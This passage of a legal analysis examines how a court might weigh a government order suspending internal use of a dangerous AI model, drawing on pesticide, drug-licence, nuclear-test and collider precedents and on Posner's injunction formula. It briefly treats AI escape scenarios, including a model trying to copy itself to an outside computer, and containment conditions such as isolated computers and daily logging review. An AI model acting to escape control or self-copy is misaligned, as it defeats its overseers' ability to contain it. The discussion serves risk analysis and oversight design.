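The developer's published warnings are the most awkward evidence for it. Its safety report may have said that the model could speed up AI research dangerously, or its chief executive may have called for the whole industry to slow down. The government would use these statements to support the finding and to argue that any customers who left were reacting to the company's words. The developer can reply that warning about a possible danger differs from admitting that the model has crossed a legal threshold, and that its researchers lost access because of the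 Secretary's order. A chief executive can also consistently want every company to slow down and object to an order that stops only one.

That reply won't work if the warning was specific. If the developer reported in February that the model had completed whole research projects without help, it can't easily tell a judge in March that the testers misread similar results. The developer could still prove that it was losing research time, but its own report would have undermined its challenge to the finding.

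## How courts have treated uncertain public danger before judgment

Even if the developer proves that the order is making it lose research time it can never recover, the judge must still consider what might happen to the public if the model goes back into use. There is no known ruling on that question for a dangerous AI capability, but judges have decided similar requests about herbicides, painkillers, a nuclear test and a particle collider, usually before anyone could show whether the danger was real.

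In some of these cases, a company asked a court to lift a safety order, as the AI developer would. In others, citizens or the government asked a court to stop something they thought could end in disaster.

### Emergency bans on farm chemicals

On February 28, 1979, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used its emergency powers over pesticides for the first time. It banned many uses of two herbicides, 2,4,5-T and Silvex, because it believed that spraying them might be causing miscarriages. Both products contained traces of a dioxin that harmed animal fetuses at extremely low doses, but the agency acted because of a new study of women in Oregon.

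The study began after nine women near Alsea, Oregon, blamed their miscarriages on forest spraying. Researchers compared six years of hospital records from the sprayed region with those from another part of the state. They found more miscarriages in the sprayed region, with a peak in June, two or three months after the heaviest spraying. They warned that a correlation does not necessarily show a cause.

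Dow Chemical, the main manufacturer, sued within a week along with 20 other plaintiffs. After four days of testimony, Judge Harvey refused to stay the ban in *Dow Chemical Co. v. Blum* (1979). He agreed that some of Dow's criticisms of the study were serious. For example, the study counted only miscarriages treated in hospital, and Dow's experts blamed the pattern on one unusual month, June 1976. But Dow mostly offered opinions about what might have gone wrong, without data showing that it had. Harvey thought a company had to show that the agency's conclusion completely lacked foundation. He ruled "with great reluctance" and said he would not have ordered the ban himself on that evidence.

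Dow also said little about what farmers and foresters would lose in one season without the herbicides. Under the pesticide law, those who wanted to keep using them had to show that the benefits outweighed the risks during the three or four months before a full hearing, but the company focused on attacking the science. An AI developer could make the same mistake by arguing only about test design at its hearing.

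Later in 1979, researchers at Oregon State University published a severe critique of the Alsea study. The ban continued anyway, Dow eventually stopped defending the product, and EPA cancelled the last uses of 2,4,5-T in 1985. Harvey had ruled 43 days after the ban began. If a court took as long to rule against the AI developer, the developer's 90-day order would be almost half over by then.

Farmers did better in *Love v. Thomas* (1988). EPA banned the weedkiller dinoseb in October 1986. Agency head Lee Thomas said that exposure posed a very serious risk of birth defects and might make male workers sterile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dinoseb Banned as Herbicide; Danger to Workers Cited*. The manufacturers asked for a hearing but gave up within two weeks. Six months after the ban, fruit and vegetable growers in the Pacific Northwest sued, arguing that they had no practical alternative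 and could use dinoseb more safely.

The growers won without disproving that dinoseb was dangerous. The trial judge found that EPA had almost no information about what the ban would cost them, and he let them use the pesticide under strict conditions. The Ninth Circuit agreed that the agency should have investigated local losses, but it cancelled the injunction because the pesticide law allowed a judge only to stay the ban, not to write new rules for using the chemical. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondent in Opposition*, filed in the Supreme Court in 1989, gives this account while arguing that the Ninth Circuit was wrong.

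Section 705 lets a judge attach conditions to a stay, such as keeping the AI model on isolated computers. If Congress instead wrote a special review clause like the one in the pesticide law, the judge might have to choose between leaving the whole ban in place and lifting it completely. A judge who takes the danger at all seriously would probably leave it in place.

The growers' victory ended in June 1988, when EPA cancelled dinoseb's registrations under a settlement with the manufacturers that let some growers in the Northwest use up existing stocks. The Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in full, in an order reproduced by Justia. Government lawyers had conceded that *Love* might sometimes make EPA hesitate before declaring an emergency. The agency did not declare another until 2024, when it banned the weedkiller DCPA, according to Crowell & Moring's *EPA’s First Emergency Suspension in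 Nearly 40 Years Targets Pesticides Containing DCPA*. Nobody has shown that the ruling caused the gap, but losing the first AI case might also make a Secretary of Commerce more cautious.

### A drug distributor's licence

In February 2012 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) suspended the licence of a Cardinal Health warehouse in Lakeland, Florida, to ship controlled drugs. The agency said the warehouse was an imminent danger because its oxycodone, a powerful painkiller, was reaching people who misused it. Cardinal supplied those people only indirectly, by selling to the pharmacies that filled their prescriptions.

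The agency's evidence was mostly about sales volume. Cardinal had sold 12.9 million doses to four pharmacies in four years, and two of those pharmacies were in Sanford, a city of about 54,000 people. One pharmacist there admitted that some of the prescriptions she filled were probably not legitimate. Some of the agency's figures were flawed. For example, it claimed that sales to the four pharmacies had risen 803 percent in a year, but it had compared two months of 2008 with all of 2009.

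Cardinal got a temporary restraining order the day after the suspension. Judge Walton then found that the agency's order didn't explain enough for him to review it, and told officials to supply their records and a fuller explanation. After they did, he refused a preliminary injunction in *Cardinal Health, Inc. v. Holder* (Walton, 2012). He thought Cardinal's likely losses were well under 1 percent of its annual revenue of more than $102 billion, and that the agency had reasonably inferred that Cardinal did not watch its customers closely enough.

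Cardinal had received less than four weeks of relief because of the agency's thin explanation, and the company's late reforms did not help much either. Cardinal had stopped supplying two of the pharmacies and cut shipments to the others, but the head of the DEA gave this little weight because it came while the company was under investigation. Officials could likewise give little weight to a safeguard that an AI developer added after a bad test result.

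The agency scheduled its own hearing for April, and Cardinal planned to appeal, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Cardinal loses this round of litigation with DEA over Lakeland DC suspension* (2012). In May the company settled and accepted a two-year suspension of the warehouse. CVS, which owned the two Sanford pharmacies, also sought an injunction against its own suspensions and lost in the trial court, according to the D.C. Circuit (2012).

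### What "imminent" meant

The pesticide and drug laws both let officials act before a hearing, but they treat imminence differently.

| Law | What officials must find | When they must expect the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Pesticide law, ordinary suspension | Continued use is likely to cause unreasonable harm, after counting benefits | During cancellation proceedings, which can take a year or two |
| Pesticide law, emergency suspension, as Harvey read it | A substantial likelihood of serious harm | During the three or four months before a suspension decision |
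| Drug law in 2012 | An "imminent danger to the public health or safety" | Not defined |
| Drug law since 2016 | A substantial likelihood of an immediate threat of death, serious injury or drug abuse | If officials do not suspend the licence at once |

Congress had not defined "emergency" in the pesticide law, so Judge Harvey compared EPA's ban to a temporary restraining order. He considered how serious, imminent and probable the harm was, what the public would lose from a ban, and what the agency knew when it acted. In the Cardinal case, Judge Walton thought a judge should ask only whether the agency's finding of imminent danger was reasonable, because Congress had written that the official "finds" such a danger.

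Harvey's definition requires that serious harm be likely within months, so it would support a developer who argued that a danger from some later model is not imminent. But the Secretary could rely on EPA's broader view, stated in 1971, that a hazard can be imminent at any point in a chain of events that may eventually hurt the public. The D.C. Circuit quoted that statement in a 1972 pesticide case. The broader view makes sense for chemicals because a person exposed this spring may develop cancer twenty years later, and officials can prevent only the exposure. The nearest equivalent for AI would be an irreversible event during the 90 days, such as the theft of the model's weights.

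The definition Congress added to the drug law in 2016 has made suspensions easier to challenge. One federal judge ruled that the DEA had not shown that a pharmacy posed an imminent danger (Pharmacy Times, *Pharmacy Receives DEA Immediate Suspension of Registration*). Court may also be the only place to object, because the DEA's own tribunal cannot review an immediate suspension. Goodwin (2019), a federal judge in West Virginia, found that limit odd.

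The most useful recent ruling for an AI developer is *Adya LLC v. U.S. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The DEA suspended an Orlando pharmacy's licence more than four months after it finished investigating, and it never explained the delay. It accused an employee of handing over opioids on March 14, but by the DEA's own account the pharmacy did not buy them until March 18. Three months after the suspension, the DEA had not scheduled a hearing.

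Judge Trevor McFadden thought the pharmacy would probably win. But he kept the ban on the three drugs that had concerned the DEA and let the pharmacy sell the others. He also set the injunction to end when the agency reached a final decision, which gave officials a reason to hurry.

Delay alone doesn't defeat an emergency order. In the Cardinal case, the DEA waited more than three months after inspecting the warehouse, and Judge Walton accepted that it needed the time to study what it found. A Secretary who had the AI test results in November and waited until March 1 would need a similar explanation. The developer should also offer to give up the specific uses that worry the government, as the Orlando pharmacy did, because that makes a partial stay look safe.

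### Requests to stop a feared catastrophe

In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission planned to explode a nuclear warhead deep under Amchitka Island, Alaska, in a test called Cannikin. Conservation groups sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead. The groups feared an earthquake, a tsunami and a leak of radioactive water.

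A trial judge ruled for the government on August 30 without giving reasons. He also stopped the groups from obtaining official documents. The Environmental Law Reporter (1971) thought this delay may have lost them the case. The government finally produced some of the papers days before the test, and they showed serious disagreement among officials. The commission had said that radioactive water would most probably take a thousand years or more to reach the sea. Russell Train, the head of the President's environmental council, relied on government geologists who thought it could happen within ten years. He also worried that the blast could set off a much larger natural earthquake.

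In *Committee for Nuclear Responsibility, Inc. v. Seaborg* (1971), the D.C. Circuit saw a substantial question about whether an underground nuclear test was legal but refused to stop it. After a hurried look at several hundred technical pages, the judges said they could not calculate the danger. They based their refusal on the government's claims that a delay would damage national defence and arms talks, though they admitted they could not assess those claims either. The Atomic Energy Commission had meanwhile begun filling the test hole with gravel, which made it impractical to recover the warhead and so increased the harm an injunction would do.

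The U.S. Supreme Court also refused to intervene, by four votes to three, on November 6, and the commission carried out the test that day. The test killed hundreds of sea otters but did not cause a great earthquake or a destructive tsunami. This does not prove that the judges were right, since a test with a 5 percent chance of disaster would end without one 19 times out of 20.

In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government asked a court to prevent a danger by stopping *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, said he had used only public sources and interviews. Government scientists replied that he had put together ideas that were still secret, while experts for the magazine said other scientists could work them out.

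In March 1979, Judge Robert Warren barred *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that the article probably would not serve as a do-it-yourself guide and that a country would need great resources to build the bomb, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He recognized that a mistaken injunction would seriously damage press freedom, but thought the risk that publication would help bring about a nuclear war justified it. In September a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* printed the article in November.

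*Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985) concerned a plan by University of California scientists to spray genetically engineered bacteria on crops to protect them from frost. The National Institutes of Health had approved the experiment, which would have been one of the first outdoor releases of a genetically engineered organism. Opponents feared that the bacteria would spread and displace the natural strain, which some scientists thought helped rain to form.

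The D.C. Circuit upheld an injunction against the experiment because officials had barely considered whether the bacteria would spread. The judges treated the lack of a proper review as the irreparable injury, without finding that the bacteria would probably do any damage. They also lifted a broader ban on approving similar experiments. Researchers finally ran field trials in 1987 and reported no environmental harm.

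This kind of claim had succeeded before, in a case about a danger much like the one in Dow's. In 1975 Michigan won a preliminary injunction against a Forest Service plan to spray 2,4,5-T. The judge found that officials had not thoroughly studied the effects on the areas involved, according to an opinion published by the Environmental Law Reporter (1978). Plaintiffs who fear a disaster have done best when they could show that the government had skipped a required study.

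Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner made a similar argument against the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes subatomic particles together, in *Sancho v. Department of Energy* (2008). They claimed that it might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a particle that would convert all matter into a strange new form. They asked a federal judge in Hawaii to halt American involvement until officials had studied the risk.

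Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case without deciding whether the collider was safe. The United States had paid less than a tenth of the cost and did not control the machine, so the environmental law did not apply. In 2010, when the collider was already running and no black hole had appeared, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal, ruling that Wagner had shown only a speculative fear. It added that an American environmental study would not have prevented the injury he feared, because the United States could not stop the collider.

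### Experts who disagree about tiny probabilities

In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), law professor Eric Johnson asks what a judge should have done if the collider case had gone further. A judge cannot check the physics, and the people who can are mostly particle physicists, whose careers may depend on the experiment. The usual method of multiplying the size of a harm by its probability also fails, because losing the planet is such a great harm that almost any probability above zero seems to justify an injunction.

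Johnson also points out that the physicists' reasons for confidence kept changing. They first thought the collider lacked the energy to make black holes. When new theories suggested it might, they argued that the holes would evaporate at once. They later added that even holes that did not evaporate would be safe, because otherwise cosmic rays would already have destroyed certain dense stars. Each argument may be sound, but the changes show that experts can be very sure of a reason they later stop relying on.

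Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg put the problem into numbers in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). When experts calculate a tiny risk, the chance that their calculation is wrong can matter more than the answer. Suppose a safety report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that its reasoning contains a serious mistake, and that if it does, the real risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then

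0.999 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 0.001 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/1,000,000.

This is about a thousand times the risk in the report. But the figures for a mistake are guesses, and a judge has no obvious way to check them either.

Johnson proposes that judges examine things they understand better than physics. They could ask whether the underlying theory is likely to change, whether the work contains signs of error, whether the organisation tends to overlook risks, and whether the people assessing the danger stand to gain from their answer. Courts already ask some of these questions about expert witnesses.

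In the AI case, a judge could ask whether the developer's engineers own shares in the company, and whether the government's testers have ever reported that a model was less capable than they expected. The judge could also check both sides' past predictions about AI models. The collider's critics and defenders had no such record, since nobody had run a machine that powerful before.

A judge who uses this approach can find that an expert is biased and still not know how large the danger is. Almost every large company and government office has an interest in the outcome, so opponents could raise doubts about nearly any project. Johnson's questions help most when a judge must decide which of two experts to believe, and much less when every expert has a stake and nobody has relevant experience.

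### Who has to show that the danger is likely

Suppose the Secretary had done nothing about the AI model and a citizens' group sued to stop the developer from using it. As the movant, the group would have to show under *Winter* that it was likely to suffer irreparable harm without an injunction. If its experts put the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent, it would lose, no matter how many people the catastrophe might kill. It might lose earlier, as Wagner did, because a plaintiff in federal court must show a credible threat of injury to himself.

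Now suppose the same experts work for the Secretary, who has ordered the developer to stop. As the movant, the developer must show that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm, while the Secretary does not have to show that a catastrophe is likely. Government lawyers can raise the 2 percent risk when the court balances the equities, and the judge may decide that it outweighs 90 days of lost research.

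In *Winter*, the environmental groups had to prove that harm was likely, while the Navy could rely on its officers' predictions. The same evidence about an AI model can therefore be enough for the government but not for a private group.

The Secretary still has a burden under the statute that authorizes the order. If Congress required an "imminent" danger, the Secretary's finding of one must be reasonable. The Orlando pharmacy case shows that a judge may enforce such a word strictly. If the government loses on March 10 and asks an appeals court to restore the order, it must also show its own irreparable injury, and it will probably argue that being unable to enforce the order is enough.

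Courts have good reasons to treat the government differently from private plaintiffs. Congress gave the decision to an official who answers to the President and can gather evidence from every developer. If any citizen could stop an experiment by describing a remote disaster, opponents could block much useful research. A private plaintiff who is wrong also risks little beyond legal costs and perhaps a small bond.

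But deference to the government doesn't always favour caution. In the herbicide and painkiller cases, officials wanted to prevent a risk, but in *Seaborg*, the Amchitka case, the judges deferred to officials who wanted to take one. If the military were using the AI model and citizens sued to stop it, a court that followed *Seaborg* would probably let the military continue.

A judge today might examine the government's claims more closely than the D.C. Circuit did in 1971. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the judge did not accept national security as a sufficient answer. The *Seaborg* judges also had only days, partly because the government resisted releasing documents. A judge in the AI case could fairly give less weight to a danger if the Secretary had held back test results that would let the developer challenge it.

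### Whether AI risk is too diffuse to count

The developer will say that the danger from its model is too diffuse to justify a ban. It could raise three objections, some stronger than others: that the Secretary cannot name anyone who will be hurt, that other companies have similar models, and that nothing will happen unless somebody later does something harmful.

The lack of an identifiable victim barely weakens the government's case. The EPA could not name a woman who would miscarry if foresters sprayed 2,4,5-T that spring, and the DEA did not have to predict which of Cardinal's pills would kill someone. Public safety laws protect groups of people because officials usually cannot know in advance who will be hurt. The lack of an identifiable victim would be a much stronger objection to a private plaintiff's case, because private plaintiffs must show a threat to themselves.

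The existence of similar models can weaken the government's case a lot or hardly at all, depending on how the harm would happen. Suppose four developers each run a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing a serious accident in the next 90 days, and that the accidents are independent. The chance of at least one accident is about 3.9 percent. If the Secretary suspends one model, that chance falls to about 3.0 percent. The other three models do not make the suspended model any safer, so the suspension removes nearly all the risk that its developer added.

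Misuse by outsiders is different because suspending one model prevents only the harm they could not do with another. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that criminals will use the model for a major cyberattack, and that nine times out of ten they could do the same damage with a rival's model. Suspending the model then reduces the risk only from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. Anthropic made this kind of argument about Fable 5 when it reported that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. In the *Progressive* case, the injunction lost its purpose once a newspaper had published similar information.

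The 90-day order concerns the developer's own use of its model for research, so the accident calculation fits it better than the argument about rival models does. That argument would be stronger against a ban on releasing the model to the public.

The Secretary can also restrict substitutes, as EPA did when it banned Silvex partly because people would probably use it in place of 2,4,5-T, or start with one company. The Supreme Court said in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), a case about greenhouse gases, that agencies generally do not solve massive problems all at once. But if the Secretary leaves equally capable rivals alone for months without explanation, a judge may doubt that the danger is an emergency.

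A developer can also hurt its case by pointing to rivals. In the Cardinal case, Walton noted that other distributors could supply Florida's patients, so the public would lose little from the suspension. If an AI developer says that three other companies offer equally good models, the government can answer that customers and scientists can use those models for 90 days.

Judges have allowed restraints on a party even when the harm depended on what others did later. Cardinal lost even though its painkillers passed through pharmacies and their customers before anyone misused them. Warren stopped the hydrogen-bomb article even though a foreign government would still have had to build the bomb.

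The government needs evidence that the chain of events leading to harm is real. The DEA had years of sales records, pharmacists' admissions and a drug problem that was already killing people in Florida. Nobody has seen automated AI research lead to a catastrophe. The Secretary might have to argue that the model will find a better training method, that the developer will use it to build a successor, that the successor will escape control, and that it will then do great damage. If each step has a 50 percent chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all four is about 6 percent. A judge could still give that risk some weight, but the Secretary would have trouble calling the harm likely or showing that it would happen within 90 days.

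The objection is strongest when the developer controls the next step. If the model cannot cause the feared harm until the company trains a successor, a judge could let researchers use the model on condition that they don't begin that training before the court rules. The Secretary could oppose the condition with evidence that the developer had broken similar promises. Cardinal had promised in 2008 to watch its customers more closely, and its failure to do so was one of the main reasons the DEA gave for suspending the warehouse again.

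## Comparing the two possible errors

On March 10 the judge has to decide whether to grant a stay before knowing who will win the case, so either decision could be a mistake. If the judge refuses a stay and the developer later wins, the developer will have lost research time to an unlawful order. If the judge grants one and the government later wins, the public will have faced a danger that the Secretary was entitled to prevent.

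### Posner's formula

In 1978 the law professor John Leubsdorf argued that a court in this position should try to minimize the expected harm from being wrong. Posner (1986) expressed this idea as a formula in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*. Hospital Products, a struggling maker of surgical staplers, had told dealers that American Hospital Supply was no longer its authorized distributor. The distributor sued for breach of contract and won a preliminary injunction that restored the arrangement until trial.

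Each company could point to harm that a later payment might not repair. The distributor held between $10 million and $30 million of unsold staplers and would struggle to collect damages from an insolvent supplier. The supplier filed for bankruptcy two months after the injunction and blamed the injunction. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the injunction two to one.

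Let P be the chance that the movant will win the case. Refusing relief is a mistake only if the movant deserves to win, so the expected cost of refusing is P multiplied by the movant's irreparable harm. Granting relief is a mistake only if the movant deserves to lose, and the chance of that is 1 − P. The judge should therefore grant relief if

P × H(movant) > (1 − P) × H(opponent),

where each H is the irreparable harm from a wrong interim decision. Rearranging this gives the chance of winning that the movant needs:

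P > H(opponent) ÷ [H(movant) + H(opponent)].

If the two harms are equal, the movant needs a better than even chance of winning. If the opponent's harm is three times as large, the movant needs more than a 75 percent chance. If the movant's harm is more than four times as large, a 20 percent chance could be enough, although *Winter* now requires that the movant be likely to succeed.

Posner offered the formula as a summary of the usual four factors and never put numbers into it. He also let judges count harm to outsiders on either side. That matters in the AI case because almost all the harm on the government's side would fall on people who are not in court.

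### An example with assumed numbers

The numbers and calculations here are illustrative and do not come from any court or scholar. Suppose the developer has a 60 percent chance of winning and would lose an unrecoverable $3 billion if the order stayed in force from March 10 to May 30. The expected loss from wrongly refusing a stay is 0.6 × $3 billion, or $1.8 billion. The expected loss from wrongly granting one is 0.4 times the expected harm to the public. The two are equal when that harm is $4.5 billion, so the judge should grant the stay if the expected harm is below that amount.

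The expected harm is the cost of a possible catastrophe multiplied by how much the stay raises its probability. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the expected harm reaches the break-even point of $4.5 billion when the stay raises the probability by 0.45 percentage points. If it would cost $1 billion, the judge should grant the stay at any probability, because even a certain loss would be less than $4.5 billion.

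Only the added probability counts, so the judge should leave out any harm that would be just as likely without the stay.

### Unlawful findings that are still true

The formula multiplies the opponent's harm by 1 − P, on the assumption that the harm doesn't matter if the movant is in the right. That makes sense for a contract, because a supplier that has to honour its promises loses money it had no right to. Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, likewise leaves out a defendant's costs if they are just the costs of following the law.

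An AI model can be dangerous even if its developer deserves to win. If the Secretary forgot to consult another agency when Congress required it, the developer should win, but anyone the model harms during the stay will be harmed just as badly.

If the judge counts the danger regardless of who wins, the judge compares P × H(movant) with the whole expected harm to the public. In the example, the judge should grant a stay only if that harm is below $1.8 billion. The break-even probability for a $1 trillion catastrophe falls from 0.45 percent to 0.18 percent. A $1 billion catastrophe would still not justify refusing the stay.

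This version assumes that a win for the developer would reveal nothing about the danger. But if the developer wins because the testers misread their results, much of the danger was never there. Suppose the developer's 60 percent chance of winning is made up of a 40 percent chance of winning on procedure and a 20 percent chance of showing that the finding is false. The danger then remains in 80 percent of cases, and the judge should grant a stay if the expected harm in those cases is below $1.8 billion ÷ 0.8, or $2.25 billion. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, the break-even probability is about 0.23 percent.

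A missed procedural step is usually easier to prove than a bad test, but proving it does not reassure the judge about the model. A developer with a good procedural claim should therefore also present any evidence it has that the tests were wrong.

Judges defer to officials, who may be mistaken, so the government can be likely to win even if the model is not dangerous. The estimate of the danger also has to allow for that possibility.

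When courts give final judgment, they already recognize that a legally flawed decision may still be factually correct. In *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), the D.C. Circuit found that the commission had not adequately explained how it charged fees to nuclear companies, but left the fees in place while the commission reconsidered them. The court weighed how serious the flaw was and how much disruption striking down the rule would cause. If a judge can leave a flawed order in force after the developer has won, the danger of suspending the order should also count when a judge considers a stay or preliminary injunction, before the outcome is known.

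### Tiny chances of enormous losses

A large enough catastrophe can decide the comparison by itself. With the danger counted in full, the break-even probability for a loss of $1,000 trillion is 0.00018 percent, or about one in 560,000. If the Secretary treats human extinction as an infinite loss, any probability above zero outweighs the harm to the developer, and no developer could ever get a stay. The developer could make the same kind of argument by claiming that its model might prevent some other disaster.

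A judge could ignore probabilities below a fixed cut-off, but any cut-off would be arbitrary, and small risks add up. Suppose the cut-off is 0.1 percent and 100 models each carry an independent 0.09 percent risk of catastrophe. The judge would ignore all 100 risks, even though the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 8.6 percent.

A court would do better to require evidence for the probability of a catastrophe before multiplying it by the size of the harm. The Secretary would have to explain which test results suggest that using this model until May 30 makes a catastrophe more likely, and roughly by how much. Saying that he can't rule one out would not be enough. A log showing that the model had tried to copy itself to an outside computer would be some evidence.

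That requirement excludes invented risks, but a small risk supported by good evidence can still outweigh everything else. A one in 10,000 chance of losing $100 trillion is an expected loss of $10 billion, more than three times what the developer stands to lose. A judge who accepted both figures should refuse an unconditional stay, even though the catastrophe would almost certainly not happen.

### Inputs that judges cannot measure

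Judge Luther Swygert, dissenting in the stapler case, thought nobody could put a number on any part of the formula. He predicted that lawyers would "dust off their calculators" and present ordinary arguments as mathematics. Linda Mullenix's *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* (1987) reports that some trial judges adopted the formula but were plainly unsure how to use it.

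Douglas Laycock, a leading scholar of remedies whom Bray quotes, objects that even in theory the harm on each side is a range of possible events with different probabilities, not a single figure. He would have judges think in words, calling a case strong or weak and a harm severe or slight.

Estimates of expected harm can range very widely when the risk is catastrophic. If one expert puts the added chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 0.02 percent and another puts it at 2 percent, the expected harm is $200 million by the first estimate and $20 billion by the second. The judge should grant the stay if the first expert is right and refuse it if the second is, but can't use the formula to determine which expert to believe.

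It can still help the judge decide how to use the hearing. With the danger counted in full, raising the developer's chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent raises the break-even harm only from $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion, while the experts' estimates differ by a factor of 100. Questioning the experts about those estimates would therefore be more useful than refining the prediction about who will win.

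Scholars disagree about whether a judge should rely more on the likely result of the case or on the likely harms. In *Uncertainty and the Standard for Preliminary Relief* (2002), Lichtman pointed out that courts are usually as unsure about the harms as about the result. In *Irreparable Benefits* (2007), he concluded that courts should rely mainly on the likely result, because judges are good at assessing legal arguments and evidence. Bray would give the likely result less weight, because judges predict it from a thin record and tend to stick to a view once they have announced it. He would refuse relief to movants who raise no serious legal question, and otherwise concentrate on irreparable harm.

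Lichtman's advice suits arguments about what "imminent" means in a statute much better than arguments about test design, where judges have no special skill. He also accepts that ruling for the likely winner keeps the number of mistakes low, while weighing the harms may produce more mistakes but less serious ones. If one possible mistake is a catastrophe, its severity should matter more than the number of cases a judge gets right.

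### Gains the developer could keep

Lichtman mainly objects that the formula counts irreparable harms but ignores irreparable benefits. If a judge wrongly grants a stay, the developer also gains something it had no right to, such as research results that a later judgment can't take back.

He would count that gain as part of the harm from wrongly granting relief, and any undeserved gain to the opponent as part of the harm from wrongly refusing it. Suppose the research is worth $3 billion to the developer and the government gains nothing from a wrong refusal. Under Posner's original version, the judge should then refuse a stay once the expected public harm reaches $1.5 billion, instead of $4.5 billion.

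Lichtman worries mainly about incentives. A company that expects to keep whatever it learns has a reason to ask for a stay even when its case is weak. But his example is a patent dispute, where one company's gain comes from infringing another's rights. If the AI model turns out to be harmless, the public may benefit from the developer's discoveries, and a judge has less reason to count them as a harm. Lichtman also allows that wrongful losses may matter more morally than undeserved gains.

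Richard Brooks and Warren Schwartz (2005) also focused on incentives, arguing that a company whose rights are uncertain takes too many risks because it counts all the profit from its conduct but discounts the harm to others by the chance that it is acting legally. They proposed that courts grant an injunction to any plaintiff who has some legal claim and posts a bond covering the defendant's damages. In *Preliminary Injunctions* (2007), Leubsdorf replied that courts should keep considering the merits and the irreparable injury that a wrong order would do to each side's rights.

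A version of the bond could be useful for smaller AI risks if it also covered losses to the public. Suppose the developer's experts put the chance of a $1 billion accident at one in 10,000. The expected loss is $100,000, so the developer should be willing to pay an insurer that much to cover the risk. If no insurer would cover it for less than $50 million, the judge would have reason to doubt the experts' estimate.

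Nobody could honour a $1 trillion bond, however, and money can't compensate the dead. The bond works best when the possible accident is small enough that the judge should probably grant the stay even without one.

### Public costs of delay

Refusing a stay can also harm people outside the case. The model might have helped researchers repair software or develop medicines sooner. Suppose the delay would cost the public $1 billion in such benefits. A judge who counts the danger to the public regardless of who would win the case should count these benefits the same way. The break-even harm then rises from $1.8 billion to $2.8 billion.

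The developer would need to show that the public would lose those benefits. A medicine that arrives a month late still has most of its value, and rival models may do the same work in the meantime. A loss to the public also can't substitute for the developer's own injury, which it must prove under *Winter* before the judge considers the wider public interest.

Some of the developer's loss, on the other hand, may not be a loss to the public. If rivals pick up $2 billion of the $3 billion it loses, society loses only $1 billion. Posner reasoned similarly about the stapler company. He would not count its shareholders' full losses from bankruptcy, because bankruptcy mostly determines who bears the cost of a failure that has already happened. A judge who counted only society's losses, and left aside the benefits to outsiders, would cut the expected cost of refusing the stay from $1.8 billion to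 $600 million.

### Legal rights and public welfare

Some lawyers dislike the formula because it allows that reduction. The developer is asking the court to protect its legal rights, and those rights are no weaker when a competitor profits from the government's violation of them.

Eric Brooks objects that comparing harms lets a judge substitute policy for law. He imagines that the Supreme Court had been unsure whether the vaccine-or-test rule was lawful when it ruled in January 2022, and had decided the request by weighing harms. The government's power to enforce the rule would have depended on a policy assessment until final judgment months later, and on the meaning of a statute after that. In the AI case, the Secretary could enforce an order all spring because a judge feared the model, and a court could then rule in the autumn that Congress had never given him that power.

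The problem is clearest when the developer is certain to win. Posner's original formula then gives the public danger no weight, so the judge grants the stay. Lichtman agrees that a court should grant relief when the plaintiff's case is overwhelming. But a judge who counts the danger regardless of who wins would deny the stay if the expected harm exceeded the $3 billion the developer would lose without it.

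A judge could avoid both extremes by looking at why the order is probably unlawful. If the Secretary missed a step that he could complete in a week, the danger deserves nearly full weight, because a lawful order may soon replace the faulty one. The danger deserves much less weight if Congress did not let him suspend internal use at all, because leaving the order in force would give him a power that Congress had withheld, and he could not fix that by reissuing the order.

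Brooks's objection is also weaker when the law is uncertain. A judge who sees a 60 percent chance that the order is unlawful can't be sure that granting the stay follows the law, since there is a 40 percent chance that the order is lawful. Either decision exposes someone to a harm they may have a right to avoid.

### Conditional and partial stays

The judge does not have to choose between suspending the whole order and leaving it untouched. Bray notes that appeals courts have occasionally warned trial judges not to accept an all-or-nothing choice from the parties.

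Suppose an unconditional stay would add a 0.5 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $5 billion, while denying the stay would cost the developer $3 billion. The judge could instead grant a conditional stay that lets researchers use the model only on isolated computers and forbids them to train a successor. Suppose those conditions would remove 95 percent of the danger and halve the developer's loss. With the danger counted in full, the expected loss would be $5 billion under an unconditional stay, $3 billion with no stay, and $1.75 billion under the conditional stay.

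| Decision | Expected harm to the public | Expected wrongful loss to the developer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a stay | None | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Grant an unconditional stay | $5 billion | None | $5 billion |
| Grant a conditional stay | $0.25 billion | $0.9 billion | $1.15 billion |

The conditional stay is the best of the three options, but only because its conditions remove so much of the danger. If they removed only 80 percent, the remaining expected harm would be $1 billion and the total would be $1.9 billion, slightly worse than refusing a stay. In this example, the conditions must remove at least 82 percent of the danger to be worthwhile.

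Someone has to check that the developer obeys the stay's conditions. The judge could require the developer to record every experiment and let an independent engineer read the records each day. The judge could also order that the stay end automatically if anyone connects the model to the internet or starts training a successor. An engineer can check compliance with those rules quickly, whereas a condition that the developer use the model "safely" would lead to repeated disputes about what that means.

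A stay can also produce evidence. The Secretary's order forbids all internal use, so the developer can't rerun the disputed tests to prepare its case. The judge could first suspend the order for two weeks, only for joint testing on isolated computers with the government's testers in the room. The developer would recover little of its research time, but the judge would have much better evidence before deciding whether to allow more use.

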